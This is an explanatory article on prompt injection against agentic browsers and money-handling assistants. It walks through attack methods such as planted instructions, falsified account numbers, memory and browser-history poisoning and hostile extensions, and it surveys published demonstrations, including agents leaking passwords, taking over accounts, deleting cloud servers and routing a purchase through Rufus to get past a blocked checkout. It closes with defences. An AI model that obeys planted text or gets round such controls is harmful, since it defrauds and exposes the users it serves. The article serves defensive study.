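# Prompt Injection and the Detection of Changed Intent in AI Browsers and Assistants That Can Move Money

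## How an assistant is hijacked by text it reads

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model, an AI system that takes in text and produces text. An attacker writes instructions into material that the model will process, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. A chatbot that only answers questions then gives a wrong or embarrassing answer, while an assistant that can sign in to a shop or a bank can make a payment its user never wanted.

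Such assistants are now consumer products. An agentic browser is a browser in which an AI model reads pages, clicks and types, often on sites where the user is already logged in. A personal assistant does similar work across email, calendars and files, and may have its own browser. OpenAI launched such assistants, called dots, in September 2026. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists travel arrangements and budgeting among their tasks. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes them as always-on agents that each have their own computer and work across the apps the user connects.

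### The loop, and what it can reach

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. A working definition, from the Frontier Model Forum's industry brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), is a system that uses external tools to carry out goal-directed tasks for a user. The system includes a language model, tools and a harness. The tools are functions for searching an inbox, opening a page or filling in a form. The harness is ordinary software that gives the model its text and keeps a memory between tasks. The model only produces text, so it acts by writing a request to use a tool, which the harness then carries out.

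Suppose Ana asks her assistant to pay a plumber's €240 invoice for a pipe repair. The assistant can read her inbox and use her bank's website.

1. The harness puts together the developer's standing instructions, a list of tools and Ana's request, and passes all of it to the model.
2. The model responds with a request to search the inbox for the invoice.
3. The harness runs the search and adds the email and the attached invoice to the text.
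4. The model processes the whole text again, invoice included, and selects the next step, which is to open the bank's payment page.
5. The harness opens the page and adds its contents. The cycle repeats until the model has entered a payee, an account number and an amount, submitted the payment and reported back to Ana.

Engineers call this growing text the context. Ana wrote one sentence of it, and the developer wrote the standing instructions. Most of the rest is untrusted content, which is anything the agent reads that neither the user nor the system's operator wrote.

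The damage a bad step can do depends on what the assistant has access to. Since December 2, 2026, a ChatGPT dot can sign in to websites with its user's saved passwords, once the user approves. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a guide that draws on OpenAI's help pages, a password from a connected 1Password vault never reaches the model. But the dot stays signed in until the session expires, so one approval also covers later visits, and an attacker who can steer the dot during that time doesn't need the password. Memory is another risk. Dots share memories with ChatGPT, and users cannot currently view or delete a dot's individual memories. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a false premise in an agent's memory can keep shaping its actions long after the original source is gone.

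Assistants have narrower access to money so far. In November 2026 OpenAI released a digital wallet. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) says it lets agents pay by card without access to the card details and requires a security check for every purchase. The user reviews the items and the total, then approves the purchase with something like a face or fingerprint scan, according to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), which adds that OpenAI eventually wants agents to have more control. OpenAI leaves bank transfers to the user, according to its help pages as quoted by Xcelcor. The largest American banks let outside agents see customers' accounts but not move money on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Business software appears less restrictive, judging by PYMNTS's *AI Agents Start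 Paying Invoices Inside Supplier Portals* (2026). Ana's assistant can complete a transfer by itself, which is more freedom than the cautious consumer products allow, but not implausible.

### Why the model has no wall between instructions and data

Software converts text into tokens, which are short pieces of text represented as numbers, before a language model processes it. The developer's instructions, Ana's request and the plumber's email all become one sequence of tokens, and the model calculates what should come next from the whole sequence. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) traces the weakness to this step, writing that models follow instructions in content and cannot reliably rank them by where they came from.

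Willison was among those who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. SQL injection works when a programmer builds a database command by pasting a visitor's text into it. If the text contains part of a command, the database runs it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as code. Language models have no equivalent. Developers mark each part of the context to show whose text it is, and they train models to give some parts more weight than others. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence as the text, and the weighting is a learned tendency that can be strong but is not guaranteed to hold.

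The assistant also can't ignore what it reads. Ana didn't supply an account number, so her assistant has to get it, along with the amount, from the plumber's email. It has to act on the facts in the email without following any instructions there, but both arrive as ordinary sentences. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, an account from Google's Chrome security team, accepts that a planning model exposed to web content is inherently vulnerable for this reason.

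Not every planted instruction works. The same model may follow one on one run and ignore it on the next, and newer systems follow far fewer of them. In August 2026, Willison reported on a test that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in a coding tool that automatically screened actions. The result covers only one set of 72 scenarios, which the attacker had no chance to keep revising, and Willison asked for more independent confirmation.

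### An attacker who is not the user

At first, researchers who studied how to manipulate language models assumed that the attacker was the user. A user might get a chatbot to produce something its developer had forbidden. Willison calls this jailbreaking and treats it as a separate problem from prompt injection. The victim, if there is one, is usually the company that provides the chatbot.

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in content that an AI system reads while working for its user. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's chat or an account with the service. They only need to put text where the system will find it, on a web page that a search will return or in an email to the victim. The team demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which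 then ran on GPT-4, and on their own applications. Text that human readers couldn't see on a page still affected the model.

Two of their observations still hold. They compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code, because a well-placed sentence could change what the program did next. They also noticed that an attacker might only have to name a goal, because the model could work out the steps. Their list of likely targets already included personal assistants that read email and act on it, with financial gain as one motive.

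### The confused deputy

This kind of failure had a name in computer security long before language models. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates other programs, on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it recorded usage statistics. It also let customers choose a file for its debugging output. One customer, who had no right to change the company's billing file, gave the name of that file. It was in the same system directory, so the compiler's own permission allowed it to overwrite the billing records. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone tricks into using its authority for them.

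An assistant under indirect injection is a deputy of this sort. The stranger who wrote the planted text cannot log in to Ana's bank, so they rely on the assistant's access. The bank receives a properly authenticated request from Ana's session and has no obvious reason to refuse it. In Hardy's 1988 example, the customer could misdirect one file name, whereas planted text can misdirect any action the assistant is able to take.

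### The dangerous combination

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. The security firm Trail of Bits, in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, shows how the harm grows as an agent gains each one. Planted text alone can put false information into the conversation. If the agent can also send requests to other sites, the text can make it leak the conversation. If the agent can also fetch material from the user's logged-in accounts, the text can make it leak that material too.

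The conditions for stealing money are slightly different. A payment is already an action on the outside world, so Ana can lose €900 without any secret leaving her accounts. The attacker needs the assistant to read the planted text and to be able to pay. Private access matters mainly because it lets the assistant pay, through a live banking session or a stored card.

The difference affects which precautions help. The Frontier Model Forum describes a proposal that no agent should have all three parts of the trifecta at once, and some products cut off the outward channel. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, for example, limits outbound network requests so that an attacker cannot collect stolen data. But OpenAI acknowledges, in a description Willison quotes, that planted text can still affect the accuracy of a response. For someone paying a bill, a wrong account number is enough to lose the money. Ana cannot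 remove any part of the combination without giving up the errand, because the invoice is untrusted content, the bank session is private access and the payment is the act she asked for.

### Why the same-origin policy does not help

Browsers already have a strong defence against hostile pages, called the same-origin policy. A browser treats each combination of protocol, host name and port as a separate origin, and it stops scripts from one origin reading another's data. A malicious page in one tab therefore cannot read the bank balance in the next, which is largely why people can visit an unfamiliar site while logged in to their bank.

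An agent carries information across the boundary between sites. It reads a page in one tab, the text enters its context, and it then clicks in the bank's tab. No script has crossed from one origin to another, so the browser has no violation to block. Trail of Bits points out that once the context holds text from several origins, nobody can determine which of them influenced the model's output. Parker writes that in Chrome, a compromised agent that can act on any site in effect bypasses the browser's separation of sites, with severe consequences where the user is logged in.

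The closest precedent is cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. The browser attaches its cookies, the small files that identify a session, and the other site accepts the request as genuine. Websites defend against this by putting a secret value in each form that pages from other sites cannot read. An agent weakens that defence because it can load the real form with its secret value and fill it in as the user would. Trail of Bits found that agentic browsers automatically reused the user's cookies for the agent's requests, and it used this to extract data from sites where the user was logged in.

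A ban on crossing between sites would defeat much of the purpose of an agent. Parker gives the example of collecting ingredients from one site and filling a shopping cart on another. The ban would also miss attacks that stay within one site. Every message in Ana's webmail has the same web origin, whether her plumber or a stranger sent it.

### Two ways to misdirect Ana's payment

Suppose an attacker has placed text in something the assistant reads while looking for the invoice. In variant A, the text contains an instruction to send €900 to a stranger. This is a replaced task, because the assistant does something the user did not ask for. In variant B, the text contains a false notice that the plumber's account number has changed, and the new number belongs to the attacker. This is an altered detail, because the assistant still carries out the user's task but with one false value.

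| | Ana's request | Variant A: replaced task | Variant B: altered detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent payee | The plumber | A stranger | The plumber |
| Amount | €240 | €900 | €240 |
| Account that receives the money | The plumber's | The stranger's | The attacker's |

Variant A costs Ana more but leaves more evidence. Neither the payee nor the amount matches her request, and anyone reading through the assistant's steps would find a payment unrelated to a plumber. In variant B the steps look right. The assistant finds the invoice, pays €240 and reports that it has paid the plumber.

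Variant B also shows that an attack can work without giving the assistant a command. "Our account number has changed" is a statement of fact, and an assistant that refused every command in its email could still act on it. The assistant is supposed to take account numbers from a supplier's correspondence, and plumbers do sometimes change banks. Fraudsters used the same trick on human bookkeepers well before software could pay invoices. The message alone can't establish whether the new number is genuine, so Ana or her assistant needs to check it against a source the attacker did not write, such as the account she paid last time or a call to the plumber on a number she already had.

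## Kinds of attack and recorded cases

Most known attacks can be sorted by where the planted text enters and what it achieves. Ana's assistant found the text in her email, and the attacker wanted a payment, but the text could have reached the assistant in other ways and an attacker could have had a different goal.

### Where the text enters

| Entry point | Who can write there |
|---|---|
| Web page | Anyone who can publish a site and draw an agent to it |
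| Embedded advert, comment or review | Anyone who can post on someone else's site |
| Email or calendar invitation | Anyone who has the user's address |
| Payment reference | Anyone who can send the user money |
| Stored memory | Anyone whose text the agent saved during an earlier task |
| Tool description | The tool's supplier |
| Browser extension | The maker of an extension the user has installed |

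Keeping an agent away from unfamiliar websites doesn't stop strangers from emailing its user or sending them a one-cent payment. Even a reputable site can expose the agent to an attack if it displays other people's text. Trail of Bits sent a malicious direct message to an Instagram account. When the account's user asked the agent to summarize the page, it leaked contact names and snippets of messages.

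Text saved in an agent's memory may take effect only weeks later, during an unrelated task.

Tool descriptions are harder for users to see. The harness gives the model a short description of each tool, and a dishonest outside supplier who writes one can put instructions in it. None of the cases below began this way.

The maker of a browser extension can use it to send instructions directly to the agent or fake the user's clicks, without relying on the agent to read a certain page.

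### What the attack achieves

The two versions of Ana's misdirected payment were a replaced task and an altered detail. Three other outcomes matter when money is involved. With an added purchase, the attacker adds something to the user's order, which otherwise goes through as intended. With stolen credentials, the attacker obtains passwords or login tokens and can use them later without the agent. With a loosened limit, the attacker raises a spending cap, unlocks a tool or gets round a rule, so that a later instruction is less likely to be blocked. A single attack can combine several of these outcomes.

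The clearest example of an added purchase is a hypothetical one in *The Invisible Death of Customer Loyalty*, from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. A shopping agent looks for discounts on a coupon site, where planted text makes it add a $100 gift card for the attacker to the order. The shopper sees only a total, which the agent might explain as tax and fees, and approves the payment mandate, a signed record of what the agent may buy. The fraud depends on the shopper approving the total without seeing the items. Unit 42 used language models to help invent the scenario, so it is not evidence that anyone has done this.

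Trail of Bits classifies attacks differently, by the movement of data between four "trust zones". These are the chat context, which holds the agent's conversation and working state; the servers of other companies, such as the one that runs the model; the websites the user visits, each a separate zone; and the internet at large. Its four classes of violation are:

- INJECTION, which brings text from an untrusted source into the chat context.
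- CTX_IN ("context in"), which brings private data from the user's websites into the chat context.
- REV_CTX_IN ("reverse context in"), which uses data from the chat context to change something on the user's websites.
- CTX_OUT ("context out"), which sends data from the chat context to the outside internet.

The firm's thefts of data from logged-in accounts combined INJECTION, CTX_IN and CTX_OUT. A fraudulent payment can be made with only INJECTION and REV_CTX_IN, because the agent enters the attacker's details in the bank's own form. The firm demonstrated this pair, without a payment, by building a page that contained planted text and a login link. When a user asked the agent to summarise the page, the agent opened the link and silently signed the user in to an account the attacker controlled. The user might then enter private information there, thinking the account was their own.

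The scheme helps developers decide which tools an agent can safely have at once. It is less useful for sorting frauds, because sending €900 to a stranger and sending €240 to the wrong account cross the same boundaries. Readers also can't match the firm's findings to products. The firm left out the names because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure, in which researchers report a flaw privately and agree with the vendor on when to publish.

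### Demonstrations against browsers

Most of the detailed cases are demonstrations by security researchers, who attack accounts they control. Several involved Comet, Perplexity's agentic browser. *PerplexedBrowser*, from the security company Zenity's research team, describes an attack that started with a calendar invitation. When the user asked Comet to accept what looked like a normal meeting request, hidden text in the invitation sent the agent to a page with further instructions. If the user's 1Password password manager was unlocked, the agent could open the vault, reveal the stored passwords and send them to the attacker. The attack could then take over the 1Password account and lock the user out, while the requested task appeared to finish normally.

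On March 3, Zenity (2026) announced the Comet attacks as part of a family it calls PleaseFix. In August, at the Black Hat security conference, it demonstrated PleaseFix attacks on Comet, Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Microsoft's Copilot in Edge and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* summarises the attacks.

A single malicious email caused Claude in Chrome to leak the user's Gmail account and share the whole Google Drive with the attacker when the user asked for a summary of the inbox. The agent also took over the user's Slack, X and Claude accounts by resetting their passwords, which any agent can do if it can read the inbox where the reset messages arrive. The attack worked even in the mode where Claude is supposed to ask before acting.

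The Atlas demonstration came closest to theft of money. Atlas added items to the victim's Amazon cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. An OpenAI control stopped Atlas from checking out, so Atlas asked Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order on the victim's card. The control did not apply to Rufus, which could charge the same card.

Zenity also used browser history as stored memory, planting false entries that the agent later treated as facts about the user. A single click by the user or the agent could plant the entries, which stay until someone clears the history by hand. In these tests, Gemini deleted live servers in the victim's Amazon cloud account, and Atlas gave the attacker access to a private code repository. Other attacks went through software on the user's computer, and with Comet and Gemini they gave the attacker full control of the machine.

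These results are serious, but Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents, lists the attacks that worked without saying how many attempts each took. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* notes that the research did not confirm widespread exploitation.

In June 2026 the browser-security firm LayerX published BioShocking, an attack that makes a model less likely to refuse harmful requests it was trained to refuse, such as a request to leak a password. LayerX built a web page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers. Once the agent had worked out that wrong answers won, the page told it to finish the puzzle by copying login credentials from the user's work account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. All six products tested did so: Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Claude's Chrome extension. The credentials were in a harmless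 test file. The demonstration also required the user to open the malicious page and tell the agent to solve the puzzle, which is more cooperation than an attack through an unsolicited email needs.

In 2026 LayerX discovered that any extension, even one without special permissions, could feed instructions to Claude's Chrome extension, according to IANS's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome Extension Allows Threat Actors to Hijack AI Agents* (2026). In July Manifold Security reported a related flaw (Constantin, *AI agent security*, 2026). Claude's extension waited for a click before it ran one of nine built-in tasks, but it didn't check that a person had clicked, so another extension could fake the click and have Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, and as critical for users who had let Claude act without asking.

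In September, BragJack applied the idea more widely. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that malicious extensions could manipulate the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. All of these attacks require the user to have installed a hostile extension, which is harder for an attacker to arrange than sending an email. But although an extension with few permissions can normally do only limited damage, it can use the agent's access if it can steer the agent, which again makes the agent a confused deputy.

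### Demonstrations against assistants that handle money

Banks now put assistants in their own apps, and those assistants read text written by strangers. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, described a test at bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. They planted text in the description field of a €0.02 transfer. When the recipient asked the assistant for recent transactions, it retrieved the record and displayed what looked like a request from the bank to log in again.

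The request was a phishing message meant to capture the customer's login. The planted text worked by deceiving the customer, and the assistant did not redirect any payment in this test. The message was dangerous because it appeared inside the bank's own app, where real account details were available to make it convincing. Blue41, the security firm that ran the test, has since removed the bank's name from its write-up. It reports that the bank already had filters against planted instructions, but they missed this text because nothing in it looked suspicious until the assistant combined it with the rest of its input.

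Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a more dangerous flaw in the assistant of a second, unnamed bank, where the firm has its own business account. The assistant could add payees, and the web page that showed its replies would run any program code they contained. This old type of flaw, called cross-site scripting, occurs when a site treats someone's text as part of its own code. The team hid code in an invoice as white text on a white background. When a customer uploaded the invoice and asked the assistant to add the payee, the code ran inside the customer's banking session.

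In the test, the code only fetched the customer's email address and sent it to an outside server. Positive Security judged that only the bank's extra authentication step could still stop an attacker from emptying the account. Ana's errand is almost the same as the one in this test, in which a customer receives an invoice from outside and asks an assistant to deal with it.

The team also delivered the code through the reference fields of two one-cent transfers. This version is weaker evidence because, in their video, the researchers repeated some of the instructions in the customer's own request, which a real attacker couldn't do. They did this to avoid sending many such transfers through a live banking system.

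In 2025, researchers at Princeton University and the Sentient Foundation demonstrated an attack that alters the details of a transfer. They targeted agents built with ElizaOS, an open-source framework popular with cryptocurrency traders. Tech Brew's *AI agents may be vulnerable to financial attacks* describes how the researchers planted false memories that the agents later used when making transfers.

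Shaw Walters, who created ElizaOS, replied that the people who run an agent can require validation and authentication before it pays. Atharv Singh Patlan, who co-led the study, answered that such checks would not help. When an authorised person requested a transfer, the false memory changed its destination, so the person would pass the check and the attacker would get the money. Patlan's objection applies to checks of the requester's identity, but not to a check that shows the destination address to someone who knows what it should be.

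### What the vendors fixed and what they dispute

| Vendor | Finding | Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | BioShocking in Atlas | Fixed it, according to LayerX |
| Anthropic | BioShocking in Claude's extension | Tried to fix it; the patch failed, according to LayerX |
| Perplexity | BioShocking in Comet | Closed the report without acting |
| Fellou, Genspark, Sigma | BioShocking in their browsers | Did not respond |
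| Perplexity | Calendar invitation in Comet | Blocked access to local files; researchers bypassed the block twice |
| 1Password | Calendar invitation in Comet | Published advice and added protective settings |
| bunq | Planted payment reference | Fixed it; Blue41 checked the result |
| Unnamed business bank | Code in the assistant's replies | Fixed it two days after the report |

The vendors' responses to BioShocking come from LayerX's own list, so they give only LayerX's side. Mascellino (2026) reported the same outcomes in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* and had asked the vendors for comment.

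The Comet case took longest to settle. Zenity reported it to Perplexity on October 22, 2025, according to Particle.news' *Researchers Detail Calendar-Invite Hijacks in Agentic Browsers After Comet Fix*. Perplexity released a fix on January 23, 2026, the researchers bypassed it, and more patches followed in February. Each bypass reached the same files by writing the address in a different form. Zenity argues that Perplexity blocked the particular routes it was shown but did not fix the underlying problem, that the agent followed instructions from strangers. 1Password concluded that the flaw was in Perplexity's agent and not in the password manager, according to TechIntelPro.

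The unnamed bank first classified the report as a flaw that users could exploit only against themselves. It changed its mind after the researchers explained that the code could arrive in someone else's invoice. The repair took a few hours, because the bank only had to make the page display the assistant's replies as plain text. This kept the code from running but didn't stop the assistant from following planted instructions, which is a much harder problem to fix.

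Vendors also disagree about what counts as a flaw. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that some of the five vendors in the August demonstrations released patches, while others declined and described the behaviour as intended. The latter position has some merit, since people buy these products to read their email and act on it. Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury said, "This is not a bug we can patch away." OpenAI shut Atlas down on August 9, days after the demonstration, under a plan it had already announced.

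### Attempts found in the wild

None of these demonstrations had a real victim. To find out what criminals are doing, several companies have searched the public web for planted instructions.

In April 2026, Google published results from the widest search for planted instructions. The search used Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Software picked out pages with typical phrases, Google's Gemini model classified the intent, and people reviewed the results. Most of the phrases were in articles about prompt injection. Many of the real attempts were pranks, or efforts to keep AI systems off a site or to make an assistant recommend a business. A small number were meant to steal data, and others to delete files, but these were crude and often looked like experiments by individual site owners.

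Google found 32% more malicious cases in the February 2026 snapshot than in the one from November 2025. It did not give the underlying counts, so the increase could be dozens of pages or thousands. The archive also leaves out most social media, and the search could only find phrases that Google already knew to look for.

Unit 42 had reached a more alarming conclusion in March, that attackers were actively using prompt injection in attacks. Its examples include text meant to make an agent subscribe to a paid plan, donate money, buy running shoes or send $5,000 through PayPal. Unauthorised transactions made up 6.2% of the attacker intents in its data, while merely getting the AI to produce irrelevant output made up 28.6%.

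The two companies' assessments differ partly because they measured different things. Unit 42 ranked each attempt by the damage it would do if it worked, so it counts an instruction to send $5,000 as severe whether or not any agent would obey it. Google looked at how skilfully the attempts were made, so a crude instruction would rate low however large the sum.

Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, analysed ten examples for the security company Forcepoint. Two were about money, and one was the same $5,000 instruction on the same site that Unit 42 had listed. Zscaler, a third company, also lists the site selling running shoes, so adding up the companies' findings would count some attempts twice. Sewani takes the exact sum and step-by-step directions in the PayPal example as signs of an attack ready for use. They may be, but a prankster could write the same thing,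 and Sewani doesn't report that any agent paid.

The two most developed attempts are campaigns described in Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026). One used a website that posed as the documentation for programming software. The attacker filled it with search terms so that a coding agent looking for help would probably find it. Text hidden from human visitors presented a $3 licence as the solution to an error message and directed the agent to pay by card or cryptocurrency. The site also showed human programmers the same payment options. The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and tried to make AI systems rank the fake site as the real one.

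Zscaler's report does not show that any agent lost money in either campaign. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site's charge, and Zscaler suggests they may have come from earlier attacks. However, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*, an entry in an incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), states that the campaigns caused financial losses. The monitor labels the entry's text as AI-generated.

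The entry may have confused the campaigns with Zscaler's own experiment. The company built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit, and sent it to the fake documentation in a closed test environment with no real money. It repeated the test with 26 language models. Four paid: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. In the DeBank test, two of the 26 accepted the fake site as genuine under some conditions, but none did when Zscaler also supplied the official site for comparison. That result supports checking the plumber's new account number against the one Ana paid last time.

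### Recorded losses

The best-documented theft happened on May 4, 2026, and involved two AI systems. Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers posts on the social network X. Bankrbot carries out cryptocurrency transactions that users request in public posts, and it had automatically set up a wallet for Grok's X account. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* quotes Bankrbot's founder as saying that nobody at xAI administered the wallet and that Grok's account had full control of it. Anyone who could get Grok to post the right words could therefore spend the money.

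1. The attacker gave Grok's wallet a digital membership token, which unlocked the ability to make transfers.
2. The attacker posted a message in Morse code and asked Grok to translate it.
3. Grok published the translation, which was addressed to Bankrbot and requested a transfer of 3 billion tokens of a cryptocurrency called DRB.
4. Bankrbot treated Grok's post as a command from the wallet's owner and sent the tokens to the attacker.

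The attacker never had the wallet's private keys, as CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* points out. In the terms used above, the attack was a loosened limit followed by a replaced task. It differs from a typical indirect injection because Grok was doing what a member of the public had openly asked, and no user's request was interrupted. The injection happened one step later, when Bankrbot received a stranger's words from an account it was set up to obey.

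Estimates of the loss depend on the price of DRB. BeInCrypto put it at roughly $150,000, Giskard (2026) at $150,000 to $174,000, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* at about $200,000. The attacker sold the tokens almost immediately. About 80% of the money later came back, but according to Giskard this happened only after other DRB holders had identified the attacker. The rest was still in dispute when BeInCrypto reported on the case.

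Another cryptocurrency agent, Lobstar Wilde, also sent away tokens, but reports described the transfer as an error with no attacker. The agent caused the loss, but a defence against planted text would not have prevented it.

### What the record can show about frequency and loss

The demonstrations show that attacks are possible, but not how often they happen. They also reflect which products researchers choose to test. Comet and Claude appear in many of the disclosures, possibly because they are easier to attack or because more people have tried. Most of the firms that publish these findings sell protection against such attacks, and they have little reason to publicise a test in which the agent resisted one.

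Searches of the web count planted instructions but don't show whether an agent read or obeyed them. They also cover public pages, while Ana's risk is mostly in her inbox and bank records, which no outside company can scan in the same way.

The clearest theft involved cryptocurrency, probably because the evidence was public. Bankrbot announced the transfer publicly, and anyone could follow the tokens on a shared ledger. Ana's €240 payment would leave almost no public trace. She might hear of the problem only when the plumber asked for the money, and if she put it down to ordinary invoice fraud, as she easily could, nobody would record it as prompt injection.

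Victims who do suspect the agent may struggle to prove it. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) points out that a claim may depend on logs held by the agent's provider, the same company the victim would be claiming against. OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms capped their liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. A customer with a small loss has little to gain from pursuing it, and cases are less likely to be recorded when customers don't complain.

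The record omits unreported thefts, but it is also inflated by entries like the OECD's on the Zscaler campaigns. A single theft of about $150,000, most of it returned, is therefore a poor guide to the true total, and it can't show whether such losses are rare or common and hidden. Even a complete list of thefts would not give Ana the odds of theft for her own payment, because she would also need the number of payments that agents make without trouble, which none of these sources gives.

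## The case for training models to resist

OpenAI and Anthropic think they can lower Ana's odds by building models that recognise planted instructions and ignore them. Neither promises to bring the odds to zero. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares the problem to online scams and concludes that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that no browser agent is immune, and that it hoped agents could eventually handle high-value tasks without significant risk.

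Much of this view comes from a comparison with fraud. A firm can't stop strangers from sending its bookkeeper fake invoices, so it trains the bookkeeper, filters the mail and accepts that a few will get through. OpenAI wants users to be able to trust an agent as they would "a highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend". Training also suits the assistant's work, because a well-trained model can use the facts in the plumber's email and ignore any instructions in it. Stricter designs may lose some of that flexibility.

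A fraudster who fools one bookkeeper has to start again with the next, but many people use the same AI model, so a text that fools one person's assistant may fool others too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which reports the company's tests of that model, warns that a single text planted on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it. Even a low success rate matters if the same text reaches many assistants.

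### Ranking instructions by source

Developers start by giving the model an order of authority, which OpenAI researchers called the instruction hierarchy in 2024. The developer's standing instructions come first and the user's request second. Text that a tool returns, such as an email or a web page, has no authority of its own. The model has to learn this order from examples.

1. Developers create a task in which the tool's output contains a planted instruction.
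2. They pair it with the response the assistant should have given if the instruction had not been there.
3. They train the model to produce that response instead of obeying the planted text.
4. They mix in cases where following a lower-ranked instruction is harmless and useful, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything it reads.

*BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes two research systems that build on the idea. StruQ puts the prompt and the data in separate channels, using reserved markers that an attacker cannot write, and trains the model to follow instructions only in the prompt channel. Meta SecAlign trains a model on examples of injections so that it favours the safe response. Both make the boundary between prompt and data clearer, but the model's adherence to it is still a learned tendency.

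Anthropic trains Claude to resist injections through reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded according to how well it does a task. It puts injections into simulated web pages and rewards Claude for identifying them and refusing to comply, even when the text sounds official or urgent. According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI trained GPT-5 to ignore injections in web pages and tool results, and cut off live connections after some tool calls to limit leaks.

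A developer can also mark untrusted text without retraining the model. Microsoft researchers proposed this technique, called spotlighting, in 2024. In its simplest form, the harness puts markers before and after the text. A stronger form inserts an unusual character between all the words, and a third encodes the whole text so that it no longer looks like ordinary language. The standing instructions explain the marking and tell the model not to obey any text that carries it. If Ana's assistant used the second form, a sentence planted in the plumber's email would be marked like the rest of the email, because the harness adds the marks after the attacker has written it. The model would still have to follow the instruction not to obey marked text, and the encoded form only works with a model that can decode text reliably.

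### OpenAI's automated attacker

A model trained on known attacks may still fail against a new one, so developers need to keep looking for new attacks, which is called red teaming. People do much of this work, but OpenAI has also trained a language model to attack its browser agent.

1. The attacking model writes a candidate injection.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent as if it had come across that text, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
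3. The attacking model uses the record to revise the injection, and repeats the cycle several times before it commits to a final version.
4. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to successful attacks.

OpenAI chose this method because a serious attack can take many steps, and whether it worked is only clear at the end. The attacker learned to steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and it found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports. In one demonstration, it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead.

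OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against its best automated attacker, concentrating on the attacks that currently work. It also uses records of these attacks to improve monitoring and the safety instructions in the model's context, and it can add techniques it sees real attackers use. By December 2025, one round of this process had produced a new model for all Atlas users.

OpenAI expects to stay ahead of criminals because its attacker can see reasoning that outsiders cannot and has more computing power. These advantages don't guarantee that the company will find the weaknesses that others find. OpenAI's account gives no success rates from before or after the update, so the size of the improvement is unknown. In August 2026, eight months later, Zenity still got Atlas to fill a victim's Amazon cart and change the delivery address.

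### Scanning what the agent reads

Companies also put a separate classifier, a model that only labels its input, between the web and the agent. The classifier cannot make payments, so an attacker's text has to both look harmless to the classifier and redirect the agent.

BrowseSafe is the best-documented example. Perplexity developed it with university researchers and published a detector and a benchmark (a standard set of test cases). The first benchmark had 14,719 pages based on text from real websites. Zhang and colleagues added attacks of eleven types to some pages and harmless elements that resembled attacks to all of them, so that a detector couldn't succeed by looking for suspicious words.

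The detector treats everything a web tool fetches as untrusted and scans it before the agent sees it. According to AI News, uncertain cases go to a slower, more capable model, and new or borderline cases become training examples. AIGazine reports that the detector reached an F1 score of 90.4%, compared with 86.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 85.5% for GPT-5. F1 combines the share of flagged pages that contain an attack with the share of attacks that the detector flags, and it is low if either share is low.

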